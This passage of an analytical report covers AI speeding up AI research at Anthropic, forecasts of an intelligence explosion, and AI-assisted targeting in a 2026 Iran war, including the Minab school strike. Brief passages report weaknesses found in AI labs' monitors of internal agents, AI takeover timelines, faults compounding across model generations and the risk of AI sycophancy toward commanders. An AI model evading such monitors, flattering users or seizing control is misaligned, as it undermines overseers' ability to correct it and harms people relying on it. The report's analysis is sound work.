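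When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The difference matters a great deal to a state, because its lead grows only if it speeds up more than its rivals do.

Evidence from OpenAI and Google is more limited, and nobody has published an outside study of either company as thorough as METR's. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had made one important piece of the Gemini models' training code 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent, a small but real gain in a working system. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its goal was to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz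 considers METR's finding consistent with what OpenAI says about its own progress.

### How research gains could compound

A faster laboratory is useful in itself. The stronger claim is that the speed-up feeds on itself:

1. A company trains a model and gives its researchers as many copies as its chips can run.
2. The copies write code and run experiments, so the company finds better training methods sooner.
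3. Better methods make the next model more capable for the same compute. They may also make it cheaper to run, so the same chips can hold more copies.
4. The next model is a better researcher than the last one, so the company finds the following improvements sooner still.

Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The result depends on whether the gain from each round of improvements outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

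As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company takes six months to develop its first new model, and each model makes research 30 per cent faster than the one before. The next three models take about 4.6, 3.6 and 2.7 months. If the pattern continued, all later models, however many, would arrive within about nine more months. If a second company starts the same way but its gain halves each time, from 30 per cent to 15 to 7.5, its next three models take about 4.6, 4.0 and 3.7 months, and its pace soon levels off.

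After four models, the two companies are only about six weeks apart, although one is close to an explosion and the other to a steady pace. That gap is too small to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's. A state that waits for proof that its research is compounding may therefore not get it until most of the advantage has arrived.

### Whether experiments run out of compute

An AI researcher may think a hundred times faster than a person, but an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them. Suppose that thinking and coding take 60 per cent of the time behind an improvement and experiments take 40. If AI cuts the time for thinking and coding to zero, research becomes two and a half times as fast but cannot speed up further without more chips. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a version of it, because its people cannot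 review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company also accepts that chip factories and power grids might be the real limit. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* concluded that the true lesson of the June report was that faster development needs more compute first.

People who expect an explosion reply that the 40 per cent can shrink too. A better researcher chooses more informative experiments, tries ideas on small models and stops hopeless runs early. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But some ideas work only at large scale, so small trials can mislead, and the largest experiments grow as the models get bigger.

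Past data do not settle how well research labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate this. In their basic model, labour replaces compute well. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other.

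METR's evidence from 2026 favours the optimists about speed for now. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this. A hard ceiling at the pace of 2025 now looks wrong, but one at three or five times that pace remains quite possible.

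Forecasts differ by more than a decade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) by 2030.

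Ege Erdil is much less convinced, and has long argued that automated researchers will run short of compute for experiments. When he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in April 2025, his median date for the full automation of remote work was around 2045. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a state that lent research chips to a war in 2027 could lose the AI contest, whereas on Erdil's timeline the loan would be an ordinary sacrifice.

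### AI 2027, looked back on

The best-known scenario of a company keeping its models for research is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finishes Agent-2 in January 2027 and does not release it. The official reason is that the model is too dangerous, but OpenBrain also wants it for its own research. Apart from a small circle of staff and officials, only Chinese spies know what the model can do, and they soon steal it. In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3, after using the full version internally for four months.

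"AI 2027" forecasts that a leading company would move chips from serving customers to running experiments, generating training data and further training. Running the automated researchers would take only a small share of the chips. In the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed, yet its methods improve only about four times as fast as before because other steps slow the work. The forecast still reaches an intelligence explosion despite this severe bottleneck. The Pentagon plays a minor part at this stage. It hires OpenBrain for cyber work and data analysis, but slow procurement delays the results.

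The forecast has held up better than its authors expected. By August 2026, the median estimate of Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher was as late as the end of 2028. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's subsequent report that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They have returned their estimates to 2027.

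That success covers one number, the speed-up, and METR's wide uncertainty range applies to it. The scenario's most dramatic events all fall in 2027, so nobody can check them yet. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best model from customers in order to use it more internally. As of November, Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, but it had also delayed the full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

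### A formula for the lead

The earlier example of countries A and B can become a formula, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter:

Lead after T months = L + T × (m × (1 − f)^a − r) − g + d

The lead is in months of the rival's progress at its starting pace, and all the values below are invented.

| | Meaning | Keep | Field with 20% of compute | Field with 2% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
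| L | Lead now, in months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| T | Months that pass | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| m | Leader's research speed | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| r | Rival's research speed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| f | Share of research compute moved to military work | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| a | How strongly progress depends on compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g | Months the rival gains from watching or copying | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| d | Months the leader gains from what use teaches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
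| | **Lead after a year** | **9.6** | **5.7** | **7.4** |

If the leader keeps all its AI for internal research, it gains 0.3 months on its rival every month, so its lead grows from 6 months to 9.6 over a year. If it moves a fifth of its research chips to the armed forces, its research speed falls from 1.5 to about 1.34, which makes its lead 1.9 months shorter by the end of the year than it would otherwise have been. The rival also gains three months by watching the AI in use, while the leader gains one month from what it learns, so the lead ends at 5.7 months.

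Fielding need not take that many chips. If it takes only 2 per cent of the compute, the leader loses about five days of research, but leakage still sets it back a net two months. A state in that position should worry far more about what its rival can see than about how many chips the military uses. It could, for instance, run the model in a guarded data centre or use it only where the enemy will not recognise that AI is involved.

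People disagree about how strongly research progress depends on compute, which *a* represents. If progress is proportional to compute (*a* = 1), moving a fifth of the chips loses 3.6 months of progress instead of 1.9. If the dependence is weak (*a* = 0.2), it loses 0.8 months. People who believe that compute limits research should therefore be the most reluctant to move chips to military use, but they should also expect a lower *m*, and so a smaller gain from keeping the model for internal research.

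Research speeds matter more than anything else in the formula, and the rival's speed, *r*, is the hardest to know. The American government would have to guess it even if it knew everything about Anthropic. If *m* were 1.3, the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, keeping the AI for research would give a lead of 7.2 months. If *m* were 3, the high end, the lead would be 27.6 months. If the rival sped up as much as the leader, the lead would stay at six months however fast both went.

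The formula holds *m* constant, so it understates the case for keeping a model internal if gains compound. If the leader's speed rose from 1.5 to 2 halfway through the year, keeping the model would give 12.6 months. But *g* is not zero for a model kept internal, because spies can steal it. The formula also leaves out victories, deterrence and the practice soldiers need with AI, so a state could reasonably accept a shorter lead in exchange for them.

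### What outsiders cannot see

A company that uses its best model internally knows more about the pace of AI progress than anyone else. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone who looks only at its public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A government or rival state that judges the leading company by its products could therefore be wrong about how fast the company is moving.

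*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that the factor might plausibly exceed two overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more definite than the company's real view.

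The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains the test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

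Companies also have trouble supervising the AI agents they use internally. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to IT之家, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Anthropic has to rely on AI to monitor AI, and nobody outside the company sees most of the results. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected working systems.

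If small faults in a model's behaviour carry over when it helps build its successor, they could grow from one generation to the next. Anthropic raises this possibility and admits that it might not be able to tell whether the faults are growing or shrinking. A government could then inherit a lead in systems it cannot safely use.

Openness also carries risks. Anthropic said it made its redactions to remove information that could help other developers go faster, so rivals learn that the method works but not how. Even the number alone, however, gives China a reason to spend more on automating its own research, and it may frighten a rival into considering an attack on the leading project. On balance, the American public's and Congress's need for the number probably outweighs the help it gives Beijing, which can guess most of it from the companies' boasts. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress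 subpoena the full report.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown to give work on preventing risks time to catch up with the models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier.

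The speed limit directly affects the choice between keeping a model for internal research and fielding it. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei says this let the company move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

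The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that an intelligence explosion takes six more generations of Claude, so the waits would add up to twelve weeks. The real delay would probably be even shorter, because researchers would keep working while they waited. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, test the proposal in the latest forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that forecast, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

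If American companies waited 60 days each time and Chinese companies did not, the resulting delay of 126 days could use up about half of an eight-month American lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, since there would be less to copy. A 14-day wait would cause a delay of a little over a month, which is worth accepting if the company uses the time to look for faults.

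The rule would also favour fielding over internal research. Anthropic's own commitment is only to wait two weeks before applying a new model to research that makes future AI more capable. During that time, it could still use the model for cyber defence or lend it to an intelligence agency. A government with a 90-day rule would be tempted to field an otherwise idle frontier model in a crisis.

Compliance would be difficult to check because inspectors would have to know which model was doing which job on thousands of chips. METR's stay at Anthropic shows that companies can give outsiders that kind of access and can easily withdraw it. Midway through the stay, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Checking compliance between countries is even harder. Anthropic wrote in June that it would expect to slow down or pause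 if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have so far had a chilly reception outside his own company. Until Congress acts, each American company decides for itself how soon to use its newest model to help develop the next one.

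## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and they killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces found and ranked many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that pools intelligence and proposes strikes. Maven ran Claude, the model that was also speeding up research at Anthropic. This is the largest known case of a state fielding frontier models in war.

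### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Project Maven began in 2017 under Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who feared that America was falling behind China in AI, according to RTÉ. Its first task was to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir took its place, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

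Finding and tracking objects in images is still the core of the system, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Maven in its early days. But he says it now draws on 170 sources of information. He was speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a panel discussion held about three months into the war. His account and that of Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, give roughly this sequence:

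1. Radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data flow into one system.
2. Computer-vision models find objects in the images, classify them and follow them as they move.
3. The software combines these detections with other intelligence on a single display. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.
4. Once someone has nominated a target, Maven works out which friendly unit is best placed to hit it, and proposes a weapon and a direction of attack.
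5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
6. Afterwards the system goes through the damage reports and draws up a new list of targets, all within minutes.

Claude became part of this system in late 2024. It let officers ask the system to list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer. It worked on top of older AI and much ordinary data processing, and Shanahan considers it fair to ask how much of Maven is AI.

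Claude was not the only language model used in the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a federal court that American forces had used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to strike more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to Middle East Eye's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions* (2026). That figure doesn't show what Grok did for any one target. The government was defending an xAI data centre in the case (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, 2026), so it had a reason to make Grok sound important.

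### What people still decided

Officers still had to approve every strike, at least formally. A three-star commander usually decides whether to hit a nominated target, though decisions on the most sensitive targets can go up to the defence secretary or the White House. How much thought goes into the decision depends on the kind of target. Officers choose and check deliberate targets, such as headquarters or radar sites, in advance. Dynamic targets appear during operations, for example when a commander leaves a bunker, and the whole process may then take only a few minutes.

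Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke on the same panel, estimated that each decision on the first day took about seventy seconds. This is a rough division of the day by the number of strikes (an even split gives 86 seconds), and nobody has published a measured review time. Several teams can review targets at once, and officers had probably approved many of the first day's targets before the war, so the estimate is not proof that nobody reviewed them. Shanahan worries more about the later weeks. In his experience, about two weeks into any American war, the planned target list runs low and commanders start demanding more targets. If AI can supply them without limit, officers may approve them without properly reviewing them.

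American rules do little to prevent this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires two senior reviews before anyone fields a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Maven only proposes targets, so it falls outside the strictest rules, and it would also fall outside the autonomous weapons treaty that governments were discussing at the United Nations in November.

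### 13,000 targets and an unfinished war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The White House said in April that these included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. After the first day, American forces struck an average of about 320 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

The first-day figure is the most quoted evidence of AI's contribution, but it is probably the weakest. Planners had prepared deliberate targets beforehand, and the number struck in one day depends mostly on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the *Washington Post* as crediting AI only "in part". Iran also made the air campaign easier. Shanahan thinks its leaders decided at the start not to contest the conventional fight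 because they knew they would lose.

AI's contribution is easier to see where delay was the problem. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations said it had cut the time to get threat warnings to cockpits from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. A warning that arrives half an hour late is nearly useless to a pilot, so the faster warnings may have saved crews. Both men were praising their own forces, but their claims are specific and fit what the software does.

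Despite these military results, the United States did not win the war. In June President Trump accepted a deal that reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route for Gulf oil, but included no nuclear agreement. Turse (2026), in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*, called this a return to the status quo. But in late November Iran, led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to use the strait, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Iran's later attacks make this claim hard to accept in full.

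O'Connor's title is harsher than his evidence, since former officials told him that the AI systems had mostly done what their makers built them to do. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted". Finding targets was no longer the bottleneck, so finding them faster no longer helped. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and Shanahan said that ten well-chosen targets might matter more than a thousand a day.

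Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the war as another failure of strategic bombing, this time with AI assistance. That seems right, since strategic bombing had failed before AI was involved and AI did not fix it. Marcus (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*) accepts that AI helped with operations but would not trust it to plan a war or predict its outcome.

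Iran fought back mostly with simple technology. It launched missiles and thousands of cheap, preprogrammed drones at American bases and radars and at the Gulf states' oil and gas plants. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found that AI had helped Iran with hacking, propaganda and surveillance but had not changed its basic way of fighting. An Iranian drone also hit an Amazon data centre, so a state that runs its models in data centres has to keep those buildings out of the enemy's range.

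### What the war cost AI research

The war seems to have diverted little compute from AI research. Nobody has published how much compute the military used, but it was not enough to stop Anthropic's models from improving about twice as fast as before while the military was using Claude in Maven. The American case therefore looks more like the earlier example of a state that moves 2 per cent of its compute to the military than the one that moves 20 per cent.

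The Pentagon is short of secure compute. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon has asked Congress to pay for its own data centres. Until it has them, a government that tried to move a large share of research chips to military work in a crisis would find many of them in data centres that cannot be used for classified training. The country therefore has less freedom to shift chips from research to war than its total number of chips suggests.

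The models in Maven were also commercial products or close variants of them. China could already learn far more about Claude and Grok from their public versions than from bomb damage in Iran. As far as outsiders know, the companies kept their most capable unreleased models in-house. In effect, the United States fielded some advanced AI while holding back the most capable models, and its main losses from fielding were missiles, money and reputation.

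### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 156, including 120 children (O'Connor), to more than 170 (Klare). Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168.

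The school building stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall was built to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps had never been updated to show the change. Someone therefore approved the strike as an attack on a military building, although it had been a school for about a decade.

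How the school got onto the target list is still in dispute. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not supervised properly, but also that AI's role is unclear. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Shanahan believes that the school was a deliberate target in an existing database and that people missed the mistake, though he calls this an opinion based on few facts. Other officials have told reporters about ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. It is safe to conclude only that the data were out of date and that no check caught the error.

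Blaming "human error" does not rule out a role for the software. A system that goes through old records faster gives people less time to question each one before anyone acts on it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. The technology could also have helped, since software could compare a target list with public maps before anyone approves it, and Google Maps showed a school at the site, according to Shanahan. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features, so they do not get them.

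The strike also gave Iran an argument at the United Nations, where its ambassador presented American military AI as an instrument of aggression. A state that keeps its AI for internal research avoids this diplomatic damage, which none of the usual measures of a lead in AI would include.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The best data on civilian harm after Maven arrived come from the much smaller war in Somalia. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, has tracked American strikes there since 2007. Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Airwars and the news site The Intercept compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of their work, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike,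 which are calculated from the other figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or hurt | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

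Maven may have contributed to both, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before it arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. That loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes alone could explain the whole increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't separate the causes. Still, the study weakens the claim that AI targeting protects civilians, because Airwars and The Intercept found no evidence that it reduced harm.

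Early Maven also performed poorly. Manson reports that its first models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, where the developers had collected thousands of hours of training footage. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. The military apparently tried out an unreliable system in a place where mistakes would attract little attention.

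### How reliable language models are in this work

Feldstein cites reports that the AI systems Israel used to choose targets in Gaza had an error rate of about 10 per cent. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Claude or Grok in the Iran war. At the Israeli rate, about 1,300 of the 13,000 targets in Iran would have been mistakes, but the Israeli systems are different, and the true number could be much lower or higher.

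Shanahan objects that the military used language models in war without testing them properly. The companies had warned that their models were not ready for some uses and recommended independent tests, and he is not convinced that anyone carried them out. He has little objection to using a model to help write an order. He worries more about using one to rank targets or draw up plans of attack, because officers may stop thinking for themselves. He would like the Pentagon to compare how well people, machines and the two together perform the same tasks. This seems the most useful proposal in the debate, because without that comparison the military cannot tell whether a newer model would improve its decisions or only speed them up.

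### What China learned

On 23 April, *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the body that runs China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a commentary urging the PLA to adopt AI faster. The commentary described the Iran campaign as the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, according to Liu in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

By June the tone was more cautious. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports on a 9 June article in the military newspaper about AI sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. The article warned that a commander's AI could confirm a plan he had already chosen and leave out the alternatives. It also described generative AI as moving rapidly into command, intelligence assessment and war games. If that is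 true, it is evidence of adoption, but a military newspaper has reasons to make the claim even if it is false.

In July Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the armed forces should make more use of AI and unmanned systems. In August Major General Zhu Xiaoqian argued in a leading Chinese defence journal that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*.

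There is much less evidence of faster adoption. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and those insisting that a human commander has the final say rose from 45 to 153. All of that growth came before the war. Lim also warns that the counts show what the institution approved for print, which may differ from what officers think or do.

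Chinese plans for a system like Maven also predate the war. Theorists at China's National University of Defense Technology wrote about Maven's use in Iran, but researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university had already described a similar system, which would combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to produce plans of attack (Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026)). For them, the war was a test of an existing idea. The most concrete sign of action is that at least seven university laboratories with military ties tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. That doesn't show they succeeded, and nothing links the attempts to Iran.

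Wikistrat (2026), a consultancy, surveyed ten China specialists in April and concluded that the PLA was quickly incorporating lessons from the war into its doctrine. Putting those lessons into practice will probably take longer. Kumar (2026) recounts in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* that the Iraq War of 2003 convinced the PLA that its services had to fight together, but it set up joint commands only in 2015–16. The PLA is richer and better organised today and could move faster, but it also has fewer experienced leaders. After Xi's purges, only one of the six officers he appointed to its top command in 2022 remains, and that officer has never led troops in the field. Lim thinks Xi hopes AI can make up for commanders he does not trust. That would give him a strong motive to adopt AI, but it would be a poor basis for using it well.

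Nine months after the war began, there is no good public evidence that it made the PLA adopt AI faster. Chinese military programmes are secret, so the lack of evidence is weak reassurance. An eight-month lead in models may also be a poor guide to how soon China could field a system like Maven, which depends at least as much on networks, data and trained officers as on models.

Some of what China learned came from American publicity. At a Palantir conference in March, Stanley demonstrated how a target is approved, and the video is on YouTube. Feldstein counted four clicks and compared it to repackaged business software. The Pentagon could have fielded Maven without explaining it on stage. A demonstration might help to deter China, and Palantir says its technology is critical to deterrence. But the war also showed China what American AI could not do. Specialists surveyed by Wikistrat reported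 that Chinese analysts had noticed how fast the United States was using up its munitions, and finding targets faster will use them up sooner. According to RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), Chinese analysts now have a clearer view of the limits of American deterrence, and Beijing may feel more confident in taking a firm line. Nearly all of the specialists in Wikistrat's survey, however, thought the war had not made a move against Taiwan more likely.

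### The argument from adoption

The main argument for fielding AI despite these drawbacks is that an organisation gains no power from AI until it has learned to use it. Richard Danzig compares an organisation that has not learned to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. On this view, a state that keeps its best AI in the laboratory may lead in research and still lose a war to a rival with worse models but better-trained officers.

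The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, even when a rival led in inventing them. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers because it spread machine tools and standard parts across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. Ding and Allan Dafoe apply this argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their example. They expect general-purpose technologies to change war late, gradually and in many places at once.

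Maven took more than eight years to go from poor object detection in Somalia to thousands of targets in Iran, and much of that time went into connecting data sources, rewriting procedures and training people. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the war had begun. By then the Pentagon had also ordered that Maven become a permanent programme. Stanley said that operational units take what the developers send them and rebuild the process to improve it, which a laboratory could not easily do for them.

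The war also exposed weaknesses. Stanley admitted that the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting them to supply chains and procurement, and that it had underestimated how long wars last. The campaign covered 13,000 targets in 38 days, and the Pentagon learned things about its stocks that it might have missed in a shorter exercise.

But most of what made Maven work in 2026 was in place before Claude arrived. Armed forces had spent about seven years using older, much weaker models, which had given them the data, the display and the users that a frontier model would need. Claude had been in the system for little more than a year when the war began. After the government barred Anthropic, the Pentagon brought in OpenAI and others to replace it. If models are that replaceable, a state can let its officers practise on last year's model and keep this year's for research.

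Militaries can learn much of the rest from exercises. The US military already uses AI to generate training scenarios, and under its 2026 AI strategy, exercises that leave AI out can face a review by the officials who control programme costs, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*. An exercise could have prepared officers for Minab. Trainers could put outdated entries into a practice target list, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many the officers catch in seventy seconds and how many in ten minutes. Such an exercise would cost almost nothing and kill no one, and China would learn nothing from it.

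Ding's work also supports keeping advanced AI for internal research more than it first appears to. The mechanism he describes consists mostly of schools, standards and a large supply of competent engineers, all of which a country can build in peacetime. He gives a reason to spread AI widely through the armed forces, but not to use the best model in the next war.

Exercises cannot supply an enemy who is really trying to win, or superiors who really demand 300 more targets by the next day. No one's target list accounted for Iran's decision to attack oil plants and shipping. But a military learns from war only if it checks the results, as Lewis points out, and the record of checking is poor. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's AI picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and American helicopters attacked it. The survivor, who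 lost an arm, says that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The Pentagon may still learn from such cases if it studies them honestly in secret, but outsiders, including Congress, cannot tell whether it does.

The strength of the adoption argument depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress is gradual, experience accumulates, and a military that starts late will be years behind. If AI research compounds, a model two years from now might write the connecting software and train its own users, and much of what officers learned on Maven would be obsolete. The Pentagon's nine years with Maven are a good reason to start practising early with whatever model is available, but a much weaker reason to take the newest model away from research.

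## AI-guided drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

An AI model's weights do not change with use, but the model can become less effective in combat as the enemy jams, hides, deceives or shoots back. Russia and Ukraine have used these countermeasures against each other's drones since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and their war offers the best evidence of how fast an AI capability loses its effect once an enemy can observe it in use.

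Ukraine's drones carry small vision models on cheap chips, whereas the Maven system in Iran used frontier models. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, explains that Ukrainian companies prefer small models because they can retrain them quickly. The case is more useful for judging what a military loses when its enemy reacts and what it learns from fighting. It can't show how much fielding AI sets back frontier research, because fielding such small models takes almost nothing away from that research.

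### How a drone finishes its attack without a pilot

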